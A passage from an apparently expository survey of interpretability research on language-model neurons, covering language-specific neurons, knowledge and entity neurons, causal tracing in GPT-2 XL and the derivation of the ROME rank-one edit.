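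Tang and colleagues found few English neurons and speculated that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer of them, but at least part of the apparent scarcity came from LAPE counting only positive activations. In the models tested with the new method, between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so LAPE could not have found them. Ablating LAPE's English neurons did no measurable damage to English, while ablating the new set raised the loss by 1.47.

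These negative neurons also seem to have a distinct role. When the researchers used them to steer the model from English into another language, it wrote in the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 1% for LAPE's English neurons. LAPE's neurons worked better for steering into English, succeeding 97% of the time, compared with 71% for the negative neurons.

Chinese was an exception. Ablating the neurons assigned only to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese by just 0.01. But ablating a set of 232 neurons assigned to both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The researchers attribute this to the characters that the two languages share. LAPE had already shown a similar overlap in LLaMA-2, where about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same.

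Ablating the single-language sets also affected tasks other than next-token prediction. In the target language, accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points on a reading test and 9.4 points on school mathematics, while accuracy in the other languages barely changed. Each set is therefore specialised for one language but used for several tasks.

### Using the neurons to improve performance

If these neurons carried a model's ability in Hindi, strengthening them might help it perform a task in Hindi that it learned in English. Mondal, Sen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). They trained the models on a task in English and tested them on the same task in Vietnamese, Hindi and either Urdu or Chinese. During the test, they fixed the target language's neurons at various values, including their average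 and 90th percentile for that language.

In the first task, XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Setting Llama's LAPE neurons to their average changed its accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. In the second task, XQuAD, the model must give the exact words in a passage that answer a question. The same change reduced the share of exact matches in Chinese from 56% to 10%. Further training of only the language neurons did not help either, and training random neurons gave similar results.

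Mondal and colleagues also conclude that setting the neurons to zero does not significantly reduce task performance. Their results support this for XNLI but only partly for XQuAD, where zeroing the LAPE neurons reduced exact matches by 9 to 33 points, depending on the model and language. Zeroing neurons chosen by another method, based on high activation values, made little difference. The two methods picked largely different neurons, so a result about one set of "Hindi neurons" may not hold for another, even in the same model.

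Gurgurov and colleagues got better results by adding to the activations instead of replacing them. They report modest gains or no change for most pairs of languages on translation, question answering and two other tasks, with translation scores rising by up to 10%. They suggest that adding preserves more of the information already in the neurons, which is plausible because overwriting a neuron with a constant removes any variation that the task depends on. Still, some of the gains are hard to attribute to the language of the activated neurons. Hindi and Urdu improved with the neurons of almost any language, and some Romance and Germanic languages improved with Chinese and Tibetan neurons.

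Other neurons may be more important for transfer between languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move the model's internal state between language-specific representations and a shared one, and reports that they are essential for reasoning. Some of these neurons are specific to one language, but a search for language-specific neurons would miss the many that are not.

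### Language, script or culture

Languages can differ in script as well as in vocabulary and grammar, as Hindi and English do. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated script from vocabulary and grammar by rewriting texts in Latin letters, which changes "नमस्ते" to "namaste" but keeps the words and their order the same. They used LAPE to find language neurons for each version.

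The two sets hardly overlapped, though they should have been nearly the same if the neurons represented Hindi as a language. For the languages with non-Latin scripts, the shared neurons typically made up less than 30% of all the neurons in the two sets combined. The sets for the rewritten texts did not resemble the English set either. By contrast, when Verma and colleagues kept the script and shuffled the words in each sentence, the overlap was often above 70% for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. These models were small, but the split between scripts persisted in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understand the rewritten text better.

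The finding is less directly relevant to French, which shares its alphabet with English. Accents and common letter sequences could still identify French without any grammar. Shared spelling might also explain some of the overlap between related languages. In Llama-3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, over two-thirds of each language's set, but the two languages are similar in both spelling and grammar.

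Culture is even harder to separate from language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* applies the entropy calculation to proverbs, survey statements about values, stories and other texts from six cultures. The researchers then removed from each culture's set any neuron that LAPE also selected for the associated language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and in Llama-3.1-8B these accounted for about 76.3% of the damage from ablating the full culture sets.

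This subtraction isolates culture less cleanly than the name for the remaining neurons, "pure culture neurons", suggests. The researchers selected the language neurons using Wikipedia and the culture neurons using a very different mixture of texts. A neuron that responds to informal Persian, or to Persian proverbs, could therefore be in the second set but not the first without representing anything about Iranian culture. A neuron could also remain because it narrowly missed the 1% cut-off for language. The study pairs each culture with one language, so its data cannot rule out these explanations. A stronger test would compare cultures within one language, for instance using German texts from Austria and Germany or English descriptions of several cultures.

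### A neuron, a set or a direction

Because of superposition, even a good set of French neurons may also have unrelated functions. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, therefore adapted LAPE to the directions, or features, that sparse autoencoders learn. They found 540 features that were each specific to one of 15 languages, out of about two million in Llama 3.2 1B.

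Suppressing these features damaged the target language and left the others more intact than suppressing language neurons did. Andrylie and colleagues also identified the language of a text by counting how many of each language's features were active. This was nearly as accurate as fastText, a dedicated classifier, whereas counting neurons worked poorly. In Gemma 2, however, neurons and features did about equally well. Some features also responded to other languages. One "Turkish" feature responded to verb endings in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" one responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

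Sets and directions are closer than they may seem. In a simple MLP, adding a fixed amount $b_i$ to every neuron in a set $S$ adds the same vector to the residual stream at every token:

$$\sum_{i \in S} b_i v_i$$

Steering with a set of neurons adds a single direction, built from their value vectors. In a gated MLP such as Llama's, each neuron's contribution is also multiplied by its second match with the input, so the direction varies from token to token. Successful steering is therefore compatible with the model representing the language as a direction, and does not show that each neuron in the set stands for the language by itself.

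For the larger models, the evidence suggests that a language depends on a set of neurons rather than a single one. Removing the neurons that the distribution-aware method selected for a language, on average fewer than one in a thousand of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons, caused severe and selective damage, whereas removing one French neuron from the largest Pythia model had almost no effect. But the set has no natural boundary. Only 15% of the neurons that either LAPE or the distribution-aware method assigned to a language in Llama-3.1-8B were selected by both. Those 989 neurons were by far the most selective, which suggests that there is a small core that different methods identify and a much larger group whose membership depends on the thresholds, the languages compared and whether negative activations count.

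## Neurons said to hold a fact or an entity

A neuron that responds to French can detect it from almost any word of a French text, but a single fact is relevant far less often. If a few neurons store the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, they should matter when the model has to name that capital and hardly at all otherwise. Researchers have looked for such neurons, and for neurons that recognise a particular person or place whatever the question about them.

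### What the labelled patterns covered

The search for such neurons grew out of the key-value interpretation of the MLP layer. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the 25 passages that most strongly activated each of 160 neurons. The patterns they named covered between 65% and 80% of the passages, depending on the layer. Only one student labelled each neuron, so we don't know how often two would have agreed.

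Many of the patterns involved particular words rather than subject matter. For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 passages ended in "press", whether the word referred to pushing a button, talking to journalists or a wrestling move. The researchers tested this further by deleting one token from the passages that most strongly activated each of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token reduced the activation more than deleting the first, though the difference was smaller in the upper layers.

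The values look even less like facts. Geva and colleagues picked out the 100 neurons whose value vectors favoured one token most strongly. For 46 of them, that token came next in at least one of the 50 passages that activated the neuron most. In a minority of cases, a whole layer's top prediction matched that of at least one neuron. In 60% of these, the correct next token was a very common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the text so far was shorter than five tokens. Single neurons seemed to hold mostly commonplace continuations. To find out whether they also hold facts, researchers had to start from a fact and work back to the neurons.

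### Working back from a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues did this in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) with BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in blanks and can read the text on both sides of a blank, whereas the models described so far read only from left to right. A typical prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___". They took 27,738 facts covering 34 relations from the PARAREL dataset, with an average of between eight and nine wordings per relation.

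For every prompt, they scored each neuron's contribution to the correct answer using integrated gradients. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the correct answer when neuron $i$ has activation $a$ at the blank, and let $\bar a_i$ be its activation in the normal run. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method raises the activation from zero to its normal value in small steps (Dai and colleagues used 20) and adds up the changes in probability. An ordinary gradient can mislead because it measures only the effect of a small change at the normal value. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" rises from 0.30 to 0.60 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 0.60 up to the normal value of 2. The gradient at 2 is zero, which suggests that the neuron is irrelevant, whereas adding up the changes gives 0.30.

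In this example the score is exactly the difference between the probability in the normal run and the probability with the neuron at zero. That is no coincidence. If only one neuron changes, the integral always works out to

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$$

so the score is the result of ablating that neuron alone. In practice the match is probably only approximate. Following the formula literally for nine prompts would take over six million runs of the model, and Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact, so their program must change many neurons at once.

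A high score shows that a neuron helps to produce "Dublin" in one sentence, but it might do so because of the sentence's grammar or vocabulary. The researchers therefore kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score on each prompt, then discarded any that did not recur in most wordings of the same fact. They first required a neuron to recur in 70% of the wordings, then adjusted this figure until each fact had between two and five neurons on average. The final average was 4.13, but because they had tuned the method to give a number in this range, it is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact involves.

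The filter removes neurons that depend on a particular wording. It can't remove a neuron that promotes capital cities in general, because the answer to every wording of the Irish fact is a capital. Such neurons may well have remained, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

### What the selected neurons do

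Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by activation instead, both interventions changed the probability by less than 2%. These changes are relative, so if BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, a 29% fall would leave it at 0.43, and "Dublin" might still be the top answer.

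The fall is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the method selected the neurons for having roughly this effect. A better test is whether they respond to the same fact in text that wasn't used to select them. Dai and colleagues collected web passages that mention both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in these passages, compared with 0.019 in passages that mention only the subject and have a random word blanked out. However, the two groups also differ in the kind of word that is missing, so a neuron that fires whenever the missing word is a city would show much the same contrast.

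Their individual examples avoid this problem because the missing word is always "Dublin". The two neurons for the Irish fact were most active on "Our trip in Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland", at 6.36. They averaged −0.30 on a sentence about enjoying Dublin as a famous Irish city. The neurons seem to respond to the capital relation, or at least to phrases that express it, and not just to the two names together.

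The researchers also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the value vectors of a fact's neurons and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. But random neurons are a weak comparison, because most are barely active on any given prompt, so changing their value vectors has little effect. Altering other neurons that are strongly active on the prompt would have been a harder test.

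Erasing a whole relation worked more cleanly. Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that occurred most often across all place-of-birth facts and set their value vectors to zero. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on birthplaces but only from 120.3 to 121.6 on other relations. BERT was already very poor at predicting birthplaces, but the effect was still highly selective. This result fits the idea that the neurons serve a type of question at least as well as the idea that each holds one person's birthplace.

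### The same search finds grammar

If the method finds stored facts, its results should change when the search starts from something other than a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on BERT using grammar. Their main test concerns words such as "this" and "these", which must agree with the noun, as in "Carl cures those horses" rather than "Carl cures that horses". They placed each of 283 combinations of such a word and a noun in 1,000 different sentences and looked for the neurons that helped BERT choose the right word.

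The search found two neurons. One, in layer 9, was identified for every combination with "these" or "those". The other, in layer 10, was identified for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". By Dai and colleagues' criteria, these two neurons would count as the ones that "know" whether a noun is plural or singular. Grammar neurons were about as easy to find as fact neurons. In the relations that Niu and colleagues list, the share of prompts in which a neuron had to recur ranged from 52% to 81% for facts and from 62% to 78% for grammar. Both kinds of neuron were in the top layers.

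Setting the plural neuron to zero also made BERT less likely to use "two", "both" and "several", although none of these had been part of the search. This suggests that the neuron does track something like plurality. But "scattered" became less likely too, and it is grammatical with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", though it occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

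The intervention had little effect on BERT's choices. BERT chose the correct word in every sentence of the main test before the intervention and in 94.8% of them afterwards. In three related tests, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite another group's evaluation of the same editing method on two larger models, T5-XL and GPT-J. The edit produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

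Niu and colleagues also argue that a real change of knowledge should carry over to other ways of expressing it. They tested this with ROME, a stronger method that edits MLP weights. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued a sentence beginning with "Rome" by calling it the capital of Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in how words follow one another, and that these do not amount to knowledge.

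The failure with "tooth pain" supports this more strongly than the failure with Rome. A link from the meaning of "toothache" to "dentist" should also cover synonyms, so the edit evidently changed something narrower. The failure with Rome is weaker evidence because a genuine memory can work in only one direction, as a phone book does when it lists numbers by name. Both tests concern what an edit changes, so they leave open how the model represented the original fact.

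An MLP layer could hold both grammar and facts, so finding grammar with the same method doesn't show that the fact neurons hold no facts. It does show that the score measures a neuron's influence on a missing word without explaining that influence. Grammar and facts also differ in an important way, because a model can choose "these" for thousands of nouns by a general regularity, but it can't infer that Ireland's capital is Dublin that way. That association has to be somewhere in the weights, whether or not one calls it knowledge.

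### A small replication in GPT-2

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) looked for knowledge neurons in GPT-2 Small and found mostly the same ones for every fact. Balogh examined the 3,072 neurons in the model's last MLP layer and identified 27 whose functions could be described individually. Five of them fire almost always together and push the prediction towards words such as "the" and "in". Balogh calls the 27 a routing group because, on this account, they adjust a prediction that other components have already made.

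Balogh applied integrated gradients to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons in the layer for each. On average, 7.3 of these belonged to the routing group, whereas a random selection would include 0.18. Eight routing neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If the neurons stored separate facts, different ones should have ranked highest for a prompt about Paris than for one about Jupiter.

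Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Balogh infers that the neurons had been suppressing the answer in favour of common words, and that the fact reaches the last layer through attention. In this view, the neurons that integrated gradients identifies influence the answer but don't store the fact.

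Twenty prompts is a small sample, but the overlap of 7.3 is so far above 0.18 that it is unlikely to be an accident. The ratio is exaggerated, as Balogh acknowledges, because 0.18 is calculated as if every neuron were equally likely to make the list, and influential neurons would be common on any such list. The 8-point rise is harder to interpret. Zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability of the answer, at least if the score follows Dai and colleagues' formula exactly. A large rise after zeroing twenty of them must come from interactions between the neurons, approximations in the scores or counting strong negative influences as well as positive ones. If the neurons promote words like "the", zeroing them could make every city more likely, right or wrong. Comparing the changes in probability for "Paris" and "Rome" would show whether the neurons hold any information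 about France.

The choice of layer limits the result more than the number of prompts does. The model has usually formed its answer by the last layer, so a fact supplied by an earlier MLP layer would already be in the residual stream. Balogh accepts that middle MLP layers may promote correct answers, and found no comparable routing group in any earlier layer.

GPT-2 Small also differs from BERT in how much the neurons identified for different facts overlap. In BERT, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, but they would have shared many if a few general-purpose neurons had dominated Dai and colleagues' results. Their paraphrase filter would not have hidden such overlap, because a neuron that matters for every prompt also matters for every wording. Balogh leaves open whether the BERT neurons store facts. The replication shows that neurons can score highly for a particular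 fact without having anything to do with it, which is a reason to check for overlap between facts in any new model.

### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Niu and colleagues took the small effect of zeroing a few neurons as evidence that those neurons don't store knowledge. The effect could also be small because the model has backups, like the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". If two pairs of neurons can each produce the answer without the other, zeroing only one pair won't change the answer.

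Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, call such groups degenerate knowledge neurons, borrowing a biological term for different structures that can do the same job. If $P(B)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the set $B$ is active, then sets $B_1, \dots, B_s$ are degenerate if

$$P(B_i) \approx P(B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_s) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\varnothing) \ll P(B_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

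Any one set of neurons works about as well as all the sets together, but the model loses the fact if all of them are removed. Earlier work had allowed only pairs of neurons, while Chen and colleagues allow sets of any size and find them by clustering. They treat two knowledge neurons as close if the connection between them is strong, and gradually raise the maximum distance for grouping neurons together. They keep the clusters that stay unchanged over a wide range of distances and can each produce the answer without the others.

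In GPT-2, suppressing some but not all of a fact's sets of neurons lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 9.3%, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with four sets, the figures were 12% and 92%. Some difference is inevitable, since suppressing all the sets removes more neurons. But when the researchers grouped the neurons using k-means, a standard clustering method, the figures were 34.4% and 38.9%, so a jump of this size depends on how the neurons are divided. The researchers' own method selects sets that can each produce the answer alone, so part of the pattern results from the selection.

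The result weakens Niu and colleagues' argument from small effects. It also makes the original claim harder to refute, because anyone can blame a failed suppression on another, undiscovered set of neurons. To settle whether the claim holds for a given fact, a researcher would have to suppress enough neurons to remove the fact reliably, then check that the model still recalls other facts about the same subject and the same relation for other subjects.

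Suppressing such neurons can change answers in larger models. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice. To answer, a model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. The researchers used a separate simple question to locate the neurons for each fact, then set both groups to zero while the model answered the combined question.

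| Model | Correct answers lost, both facts' neurons at zero | Correct answers lost, random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 64% | 26% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 92% | 4% |

Zeroing the neurons of only one of the two facts did less damage, between 32% and 53%. Amplifying both groups corrected between 31% and 38% of the answers that the models had got wrong. The study assumes that a fact involves the same neurons in a simple question and in a combined one, and these results make that assumption more plausible. The effect is also much stronger than the one Niu and colleagues found for grammar in BERT. The random comparison shows that zeroing just any neurons doesn't cause this damage, but it doesn't rule out Balogh's explanation, because zeroing neurons that matter for every factual question would also damage these answers.

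### One neuron for one person or place

All these studies look for neurons specific to a fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for neurons specific to an entity, such as a person, a city or a film. It calls these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person.

Where Dai and colleagues kept the fact the same and varied the wording, Yona and colleagues keep the entity and vary what the prompt asks about it, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They read each neuron's activation at the last token of the name and standardise it against 399 general prompts, so that a value of 5 means five standard deviations above the neuron's usual level. They then rank every neuron in the model by

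$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where $z$ is the standardised activation and both statistics run over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 32. If its standard deviation were 0.5, it would score 128. The top neuron becomes the candidate cell.

The score weights consistency so heavily that the number of prompts matters a lot. Yona and colleagues list 100 templates but report using two prompts per entity. Suppose one neuron has values of 3.00 and 3.02, and another has 8 and 12. The first scores about 900 and the second 50, although the second responds far more strongly. With over half a million neurons in the model, some will have two nearly equal values by chance. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that so few prompts can make the result unstable for individual entities, so the ranking alone is weak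 evidence.

They applied the method to 200 well-known entities in seven models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B base, which was not trained to follow instructions. The search covered all 28 of its layers, and in 99% of cases the top neuron was in the first six.

To test whether the model needs these neurons, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by numbers as low as −3. Negative numbers reverse the neuron's effect rather than just removing it. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3, a normalised measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed an automated version of this test, which required a substantial loss of recall for the entity without general damage to the model.

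In a second test, the researchers checked whether activating an entity's cell could replace giving its name. They took questions such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with the letter X. They set the vector at X to an average over many entities, so that the model would treat X as an unspecified entity, and then activated the Obama cell there. They used 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The model succeeded on 63.3% of the questions with the right cell, compared with 1.8% with another entity's cell or with the average vector alone.

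The gap is too large to dismiss, but 63.3% is an optimistic figure because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual difference from the average, and kept the one that worked best. They acknowledge that a fixed strength would be a better protocol. All the questions were about entities whose neurons had passed the suppression test, so the result doesn't apply to the other 69.

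### Aliases, misspellings and shared names

To test whether a neuron that responds to "Obama" just detects that token, Yona and colleagues repeated the search with altered names. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, number 10941 in layer 2. The acronym "FBI" and the agency's full name also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. A detector for a single token couldn't respond to all these forms. But they tested each kind of variation on only one example, and all the examples were famous names that the model will have seen in many forms.

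A few entries in the published list of cells suggest that some cells are not specific to one entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. In each pair the names end in the same word, and the method uses the activation at the last token. These neurons may recognise a place name in any of its forms, which is more than recognising its spelling but less than identifying a single entity. Turning off the Madrid cell might remove facts about both the city and the club, and a comparison with an unrelated entity such as Trump would not reveal this.

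Training Qwen2.5 to follow instructions barely affected the cells. The instruction-tuned version had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. In Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same developer, the candidates were again in early layers but the effects were weaker. The researchers had to switch their example from Obama to London to get a clear result. Models from other developers gave weaker results still:

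| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, entities for which activation worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Activating a neuron that has passed the first test works about as often in OLMo as in Qwen. But far fewer neurons pass in OLMo, and suppressing the example neuron there also damaged recall of the comparison entity. In these four models, altered names led back to the same neuron only 30% to 50% of the time. Yona and colleagues suggest that the mixture of training text may explain why Qwen stands out. It is also possible that the other models spread each entity over several neurons.

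Even Qwen can't have a separate neuron for every entity it has learned about. Its first six layers contain about 114,000 neurons, far fewer than the number of people and places with their own Wikipedia article. If well-known entities each have their own neuron, the rest must share, much as "social security" shares its neurons with unrelated phrases.

### Recognising an entity and storing its facts

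Suppose the Obama cell responds only to Obama. When it fires, it adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the model can then answer questions about his wife, birthplace and party. This could work in two quite different ways.

The vector for Obama might contain the facts themselves, with one component pointing towards "Michelle", another towards "Hawaii" and another towards "Democratic". Later layers would then only have to pick out the component needed to answer the question. Alternatively, the vector might only identify Obama, without containing facts such as whom he married. Neurons in later layers would respond to that identity and add the facts.

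Yona and colleagues' two tests cannot distinguish a neuron that holds facts from one that later layers need in order to find them. In either case, suppressing the neuron removes the facts, and activating it brings them back because the rest of the network is still there. The researchers describe the neurons as access points to facts distributed elsewhere. This goes slightly beyond what the experiments establish, but it fits more easily with a single neuron supporting so many different questions.

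One could tell the two apart by activating the cell at X and disabling the MLP layers after it. If the vector already contained "Michelle", attention heads could still carry the name to the end of the question, and the model should often answer correctly. If the disabled layers supply the name, the model should fail, although the damage from disabling whole layers would have to be measured separately. Probing the vector for birthplaces right after layer 5 would also help, as long as the probe was tested on people it had not seen in training. Otherwise, the probe could succeed by learning which birthplace goes with which identity.

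A neuron that held only the link between Ireland and Dublin would be specialised for one fact. An entity cell is specialised for one subject and is reused in every question about it, whatever the relation. The 20 birthplace neurons in BERT are specialised for one relation and are reused for many different people. A fact could therefore depend on neurons for its subject and neurons for its relation, even if no neuron is specific to that fact. In Qwen2.5-7B, almost all the entity cells are in the first six layers, which leaves 22 later layers in which the subject and relation could be combined.

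## Middle-layer MLPs and the editing of facts in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for facts in whole layers of a model rather than in single neurons. They tested which activations in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, are enough to restore an answer that the model has lost. Their results pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They then tried to replace individual facts by changing the weights of one of these layers.

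### Causal tracing in three runs

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first. The researchers run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact, but the model is now likely to get the answer wrong.
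3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The layers after it then run as normal.

Let $P$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_*^{(t,l)}$ its probability after restoring the vector at token $t$ and layer $l$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect}(t,l) = P_*^{(t,l)} - P_*$$

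Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.40 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring this one vector recovers 60% of the probability that the noise removed.

The noise has to be strong. The researchers used noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token vectors. At a third of that strength, the noise impaired the model too little for them to tell the vectors apart.

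Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten noise samples for each. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a reported total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. However, an appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points, so the true share may be closer to a third.

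Vectors at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects in the final layers. This is expected, because the model computes its prediction from the last token's final vector, so restoring that vector always restores the whole answer. A strong effect at "Needle" was not guaranteed, because it is several tokens earlier and more than thirty layers before the output.

To find out which components produce this effect, the researchers restored the outputs of either the MLP layers or the attention layers instead of the whole residual stream. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They restored ten consecutive layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, which already suggested that no single MLP layer supplies the answer.

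Individual facts also differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive word was "Windows", and the last two words hardly mattered. A correct completion does not always mean that the model has stored the fact. The model's answer to where Madame de Montesson died, for example, seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame", so it may have been a guess based on her title.

### Freezing the MLP layers

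The indirect effect of a vector includes the effects of how later layers process it. Meng and colleagues isolated the role of the MLP layers by repeating the restored run with the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the corrupted run. The restored vector could still influence the answer through attention heads, but it could not change the MLP outputs at that token.

Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference. This suggests that the early vector at "Needle" does little more than identify the Space Needle, and that the MLP layers must process it, as they already have by the higher layers, before the model can get "Seattle" from it.

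This is better evidence than restoration alone because it shows that the MLP layers do necessary work in between. As with the entity cells in Qwen2.5, it doesn't show whether the layers supply the facts or only help other components find them.

Meng and colleagues favour the first explanation. They propose that each middle MLP layer takes in an encoding of the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. Attention heads in higher layers then copy the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjecture that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLP layers.

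### Deriving the rank-one edit

If one MLP layer can store a fact, changing that layer's weights should be enough to replace the fact. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, which turns the neurons' activations into the layer's output. In GPT-2 XL this matrix has 6,400 columns, one for each neuron, and 1,600 rows.

ROME uses the terms "key" and "value" differently from Geva and colleagues, for whom each neuron has its own key and value. In ROME, a key $k$ is the full list of activations that a subject produces in the layer, and its value is the output $Wk$. A stored association can therefore be spread across every neuron in the layer.

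The derivation assumes that training has fitted $W$ as closely as possible to many pairs of keys and values, by minimising the sum of squared errors $\|Wk_i - v_i\|^2$. If the matrix $K$ has the keys as its columns and $V$ has the values, the best $W$ satisfies

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

The edited matrix $W'$ should keep this error as small as possible while mapping a chosen key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$. The standard way to impose such a condition is with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$, which adds one term:

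$$W' K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_*^T$$

Write $C$ for $KK^T$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

The condition $W'k_* = v_*$ then determines $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. The keys stored during training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 samples of the layer's activations on Wikipedia text.

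### An example in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons and two outputs, and let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that the output always equals the key. We want to map $k_* = (1, 0)$ to $v_* = (0, 1)$. The old output is $(1, 0)$ and the denominator is 1, so $\Lambda = (-1, 1)$ and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

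| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The output for (0, 1) stays the same because this key is perpendicular to $k_*$. The key (0.6, 0.8) partly aligns with $k_*$, so its output moves by 0.6 times the full change. Suppose $k_*$ stood for the Space Needle and $v_*$ for a location in Paris. Then (0, 1) would stand for an unrelated subject, and (0.6, 0.8) might stand for another Seattle landmark, whose output the edit has moved part of the way to Paris.

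For any key $k$ the general rule is

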